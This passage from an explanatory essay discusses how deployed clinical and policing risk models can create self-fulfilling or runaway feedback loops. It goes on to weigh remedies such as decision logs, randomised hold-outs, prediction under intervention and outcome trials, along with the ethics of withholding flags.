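A model can also do harm without being retrained, and its accuracy may improve as it does so. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

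Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 25 without it. Once the centre follows the model, 15 more patients die within six months, yet the model's accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.73 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. Managers who checked only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the additional deaths.

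Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that withholds an artificial lung machine from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine and they die. The next version of the model, trained on those deaths, gives similar patients a 0% chance. Even if the machines improve enough to save such patients, the data will never show it, because none of them get the machine.

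A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when a model flags high-risk patients for a treatment that works. These patients then do nearly as well as everyone else, so the model's accuracy falls and the hospital may drop a model that was saving lives. The hospital therefore can't interpret a change in accuracy well unless it knows whom it treated before, whom it treats now and whether the treatment helps.

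A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk come to harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't changed the predicted outcome for anyone. Either doctors treated patients as before, or their changes had no effect on that outcome.

The paper goes too far in concluding that a model that stays well calibrated after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If radiotherapy has no effect on some patients' survival, a model that leads doctors to stop giving it to them will stay well calibrated and spare them the side effects. The proofs also cover only a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody.

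### Police patrols and the crime they discover

Ensign and colleagues show how scrutiny can produce a runaway feedback loop. They imagine one police officer who covers two districts and visits one each day. The officer chooses the district at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer discovers goes into the record and makes another visit to the same district more likely.

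Suppose the record contains n_A crimes in district A and n_B in district B, and a visit uncovers a crime with probability λ_A or λ_B. The chance that the next recorded crime is in district A is n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B). The system would learn the true crime rates only if this chance were λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The extra factors n_A and n_B mean that past visits count as evidence of crime. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually makes almost all visits to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting record and luck.

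Crimes that police discover themselves drive this loop. Crimes that residents report enter the record regardless of where officers are patrolling, so including them weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. The researchers simulated patrols for drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California, where the first should have received 56.7% of the visits. With only discovered crimes, it ended up with all of them. With discovered and reported crimes weighted equally, their formula gives about 60%, which is still too high. The formula also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which is optimistic, especially for drug use. When the researchers simulated PredPol, commercial software that predicts where crime will happen, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

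Their remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If the officer spends 90% of days in one district, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. This brought the simulated patrols close to the right split, though with a lot of random variation. The method discards much of the data, and it may fail if the police are better at finding crime in some places than in others.

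### Loops in systems already in use

Evidence from working systems is rare. Nobody appears to have followed the whole loop, in which a flag leads to an action, the action changes the records, and a model retrained on those records performs worse. Researchers have mostly measured single steps, and not all of their results suggest a runaway feedback loop.

The Markup examined arrest records from 11 places whose police used PredPol and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime for that period. Predictions therefore seem to have had little effect on arrests in those places. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that sending police to predicted areas of a large urban jurisdiction reduced serious property crime. That would make the targeted areas look safer in later data, not more dangerous as in a runaway loop.

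In Scotland, doctors' responses to risk scores have probably affected the data used to train the next model, but the effect has not been measured. The national health service calculates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission, and family doctors can see the scores. The third version of the model came into use in 2012–13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors may already have been helping patients with high scores. The new model could therefore underestimate those patients' risk.

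One proposal is to show doctors the higher of the old and new models' scores. This helps avoid missing someone at risk and reportedly makes the scores only slightly less accurate, but it also keeps any out-of-date warnings from the old model.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this loop. It describes a log of every prediction by BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff at the University Hospital of Bern, in Switzerland, of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff ordered a blood test for lactate within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times without an alarm. The alarms may not have caused the extra tests, since doctors might have noticed the same deterioration on their own.

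The model's scores also depended on how recent the last test was. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The evaluation before launch suggested that this effect was minor, but it left out periods with missing measurements, when the problem is worst.

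Together, these findings suggest a possible feedback loop. An alarm leads to a test, and the fresh result helps keep the score high. A patient without an alarm has fewer tests, so the score drops, which reassures staff when they should be checking. High lactate is also part of the definition of circulatory failure, so extra testing could increase the number of recorded failures. The study doesn't show that this loop occurred or that it damaged a later model.

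Such evidence is scarce partly because it requires records of the scores, the actions and the outcomes, and a good estimate of what would have happened without those actions. Some models also go years without retraining. The third version of Scotland's model ran unchanged for about a decade.

### Recording flags and actions

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording when a prediction influences a patient's care. In the worked example, analysts could see from such a log that 20% of the 600 people staff helped came to harm, compared with 15% of the 400 others. From these figures alone, the two groups would seem to have similar risks. But if a trial had already shown that the help halves people's risk, analysts could double the 20% to get the first group's risk without help, 40%, and recover the correct average of 30%.

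A log is therefore useful mainly alongside a good estimate of how well the help works. It also can't fully separate the score's influence from that of everything else staff knew. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that this separation is hard even when staff record every decision.

Logs can be useful immediately, though. The log in Bern showed that 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of a patient's arrival in intensive care, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending them those alarms.

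Logging takes up storage and creates privacy risks. The Bern log contained 223,840 records for 212 patients, more than 1,000 per patient. Such logs can also contain patients' identities and traces of how individual clinicians behave, so hospitals need to limit who can read them. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping brief records of everything and detailed records only for a sample or for risky cases.

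### Randomised hold-outs

A service can avoid having to estimate how its help changed outcomes by using a hold-out. It randomly chooses some people whose scores staff won't see, and trains the next model on what happens to them. These people still get whatever care staff would give without a score. Untreated people whose scores staff did see are no substitute, because staff decided whom to treat, so the untreated are not a random sample.

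In the worked example, suppose the service hides the flags of 100 of the 1,000 people, about 60 of them at high risk. If staff don't notice those people by other means, about 30 of the 100 will come to harm, which gives the correct estimate of 30%. With visible flags, only 18 would have come to harm, so hiding the flags results in harm to about 12 more people. If staff use the time they save to help 60 of the lower-risk people, they will prevent four or five other cases, reducing the net increase to seven or eight. The estimate also has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

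Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated how large a hold-out should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300 with almost the same total number of cases, so the exact size matters little. The paper's figures imply roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among the 10,300 women, depending on which of its two estimates of the risk without a score is right. These are rough calculations from published results and synthetic data.

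They also prove that, under certain assumptions and in a large enough population, hold-outs beat both leaving a model alone and retraining it on everyone. One assumption is that a more accurate score always does more good. This isn't safe to assume, because the Yale kidney alerts were almost always right but didn't clearly help patients.

A hold-out can also reveal that a score is useless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that comparing the held-out people with everyone else amounts to a randomised trial. This works less well if staff apply what they learn from the scores to people without one. A service can reduce that problem by hiding scores from whole teams, but it then needs more people to get an equally precise answer.

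### Estimating the risk without help

Another approach is to build a model that estimates what would happen to a person under a particular course of action, including no action. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. It directly addresses who needs help, and it may not require hiding any flags.

Finding the right data is difficult. One common method gives extra weight to untreated people who resemble treated ones. It fails if staff chose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the records, as in the worked example. It also fails when a service treats everyone above a fixed score, because the data then include no untreated people above that score.

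A randomised trial of the treatment solves both problems, but analysts testing a model usually use only the untreated half. Chen and colleagues developed a way to use the treated half too. They make two estimates of each treated person's risk without treatment, one from similar untreated people and one from the treatment's estimated effect, and average them.

Simply pooling the treated and untreated halves of a trial can lead a service to choose the wrong model. The model that is best at finding people whom treatment would save looks poor in the treated half, because those people no longer come to harm. In tests on synthetic data and real medical records, the new method chose the better model more reliably than using the untreated half alone, though it still requires a trial.

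### Judging the system by outcomes

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best test of safety is to give a random subset of caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well models predict. Such monitoring could miss the harm in the radiotherapy example, which a trial that counted deaths could detect.

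Balcarcel and colleagues point out that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) offers an alternative for models that change while in use. Its method compares people near the threshold for treatment and allows for changes in the model and the threshold. The method assumes that staff can't alter the inputs to move someone across the threshold. Spanish police can redo VioGén's form before they send a case to court, which could break that assumption.

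A good result in either kind of study is a reason to keep a system, but it doesn't provide unbiased data for the next model. A service that retrains regularly still needs a hold-out or a reliable estimate of how much its help changes outcomes.

### When withholding a flag is ethical

Hiding a flag is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the flag helps. The Saudi sepsis trial hid alerts on every ward at first, when the hospitals had no proof that the alerts would save lives. Once a trial has shown a benefit, hiding flags for a hold-out group deprives people of something known to work. But that is also when help distorts the data most and a hold-out is most needed to train the next model.

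Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a hold-out group, whose scores are hidden from staff, can be the less ethical choice because everyone then gets less accurate scores. This is reasonable if a hold-out lowers total harm, but the people put at risk by it aren't the ones who benefit from the better model. A service can limit the unfairness by keeping the group small, selecting a new one each time and hiding scores only while it collects data for an update.

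A hold-out does little harm where staff would find most of the people at risk anyway, or where they have time for only a fraction of the flags. In the second case, many flagged people will go without help regardless, and hiding some flags at random mostly changes which people those are. If the usual response to a flag is intrusive and has no proven benefit, like the repeated police visits in Pasco County, the people in the hold-out may even be better off.

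Withholding a statistical estimate is also different from concealing a danger that somebody has already seen. In the Yale trials, doctors who didn't get the pop-up could still read the blood test. If a reviewer at a chatbot company has read a credible plan to attack a school, hiding it to get better training data would be indefensible. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a service must do without a hold-out, and use a less accurate model, where even one missing score is unacceptable.

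Between these extremes, a service could hide flags only for people just above the threshold and always show them for people with the highest scores. This protects the people in most danger, but the service learns nothing new about what their risk would be without help, and an effective response distorts the data most for this group.
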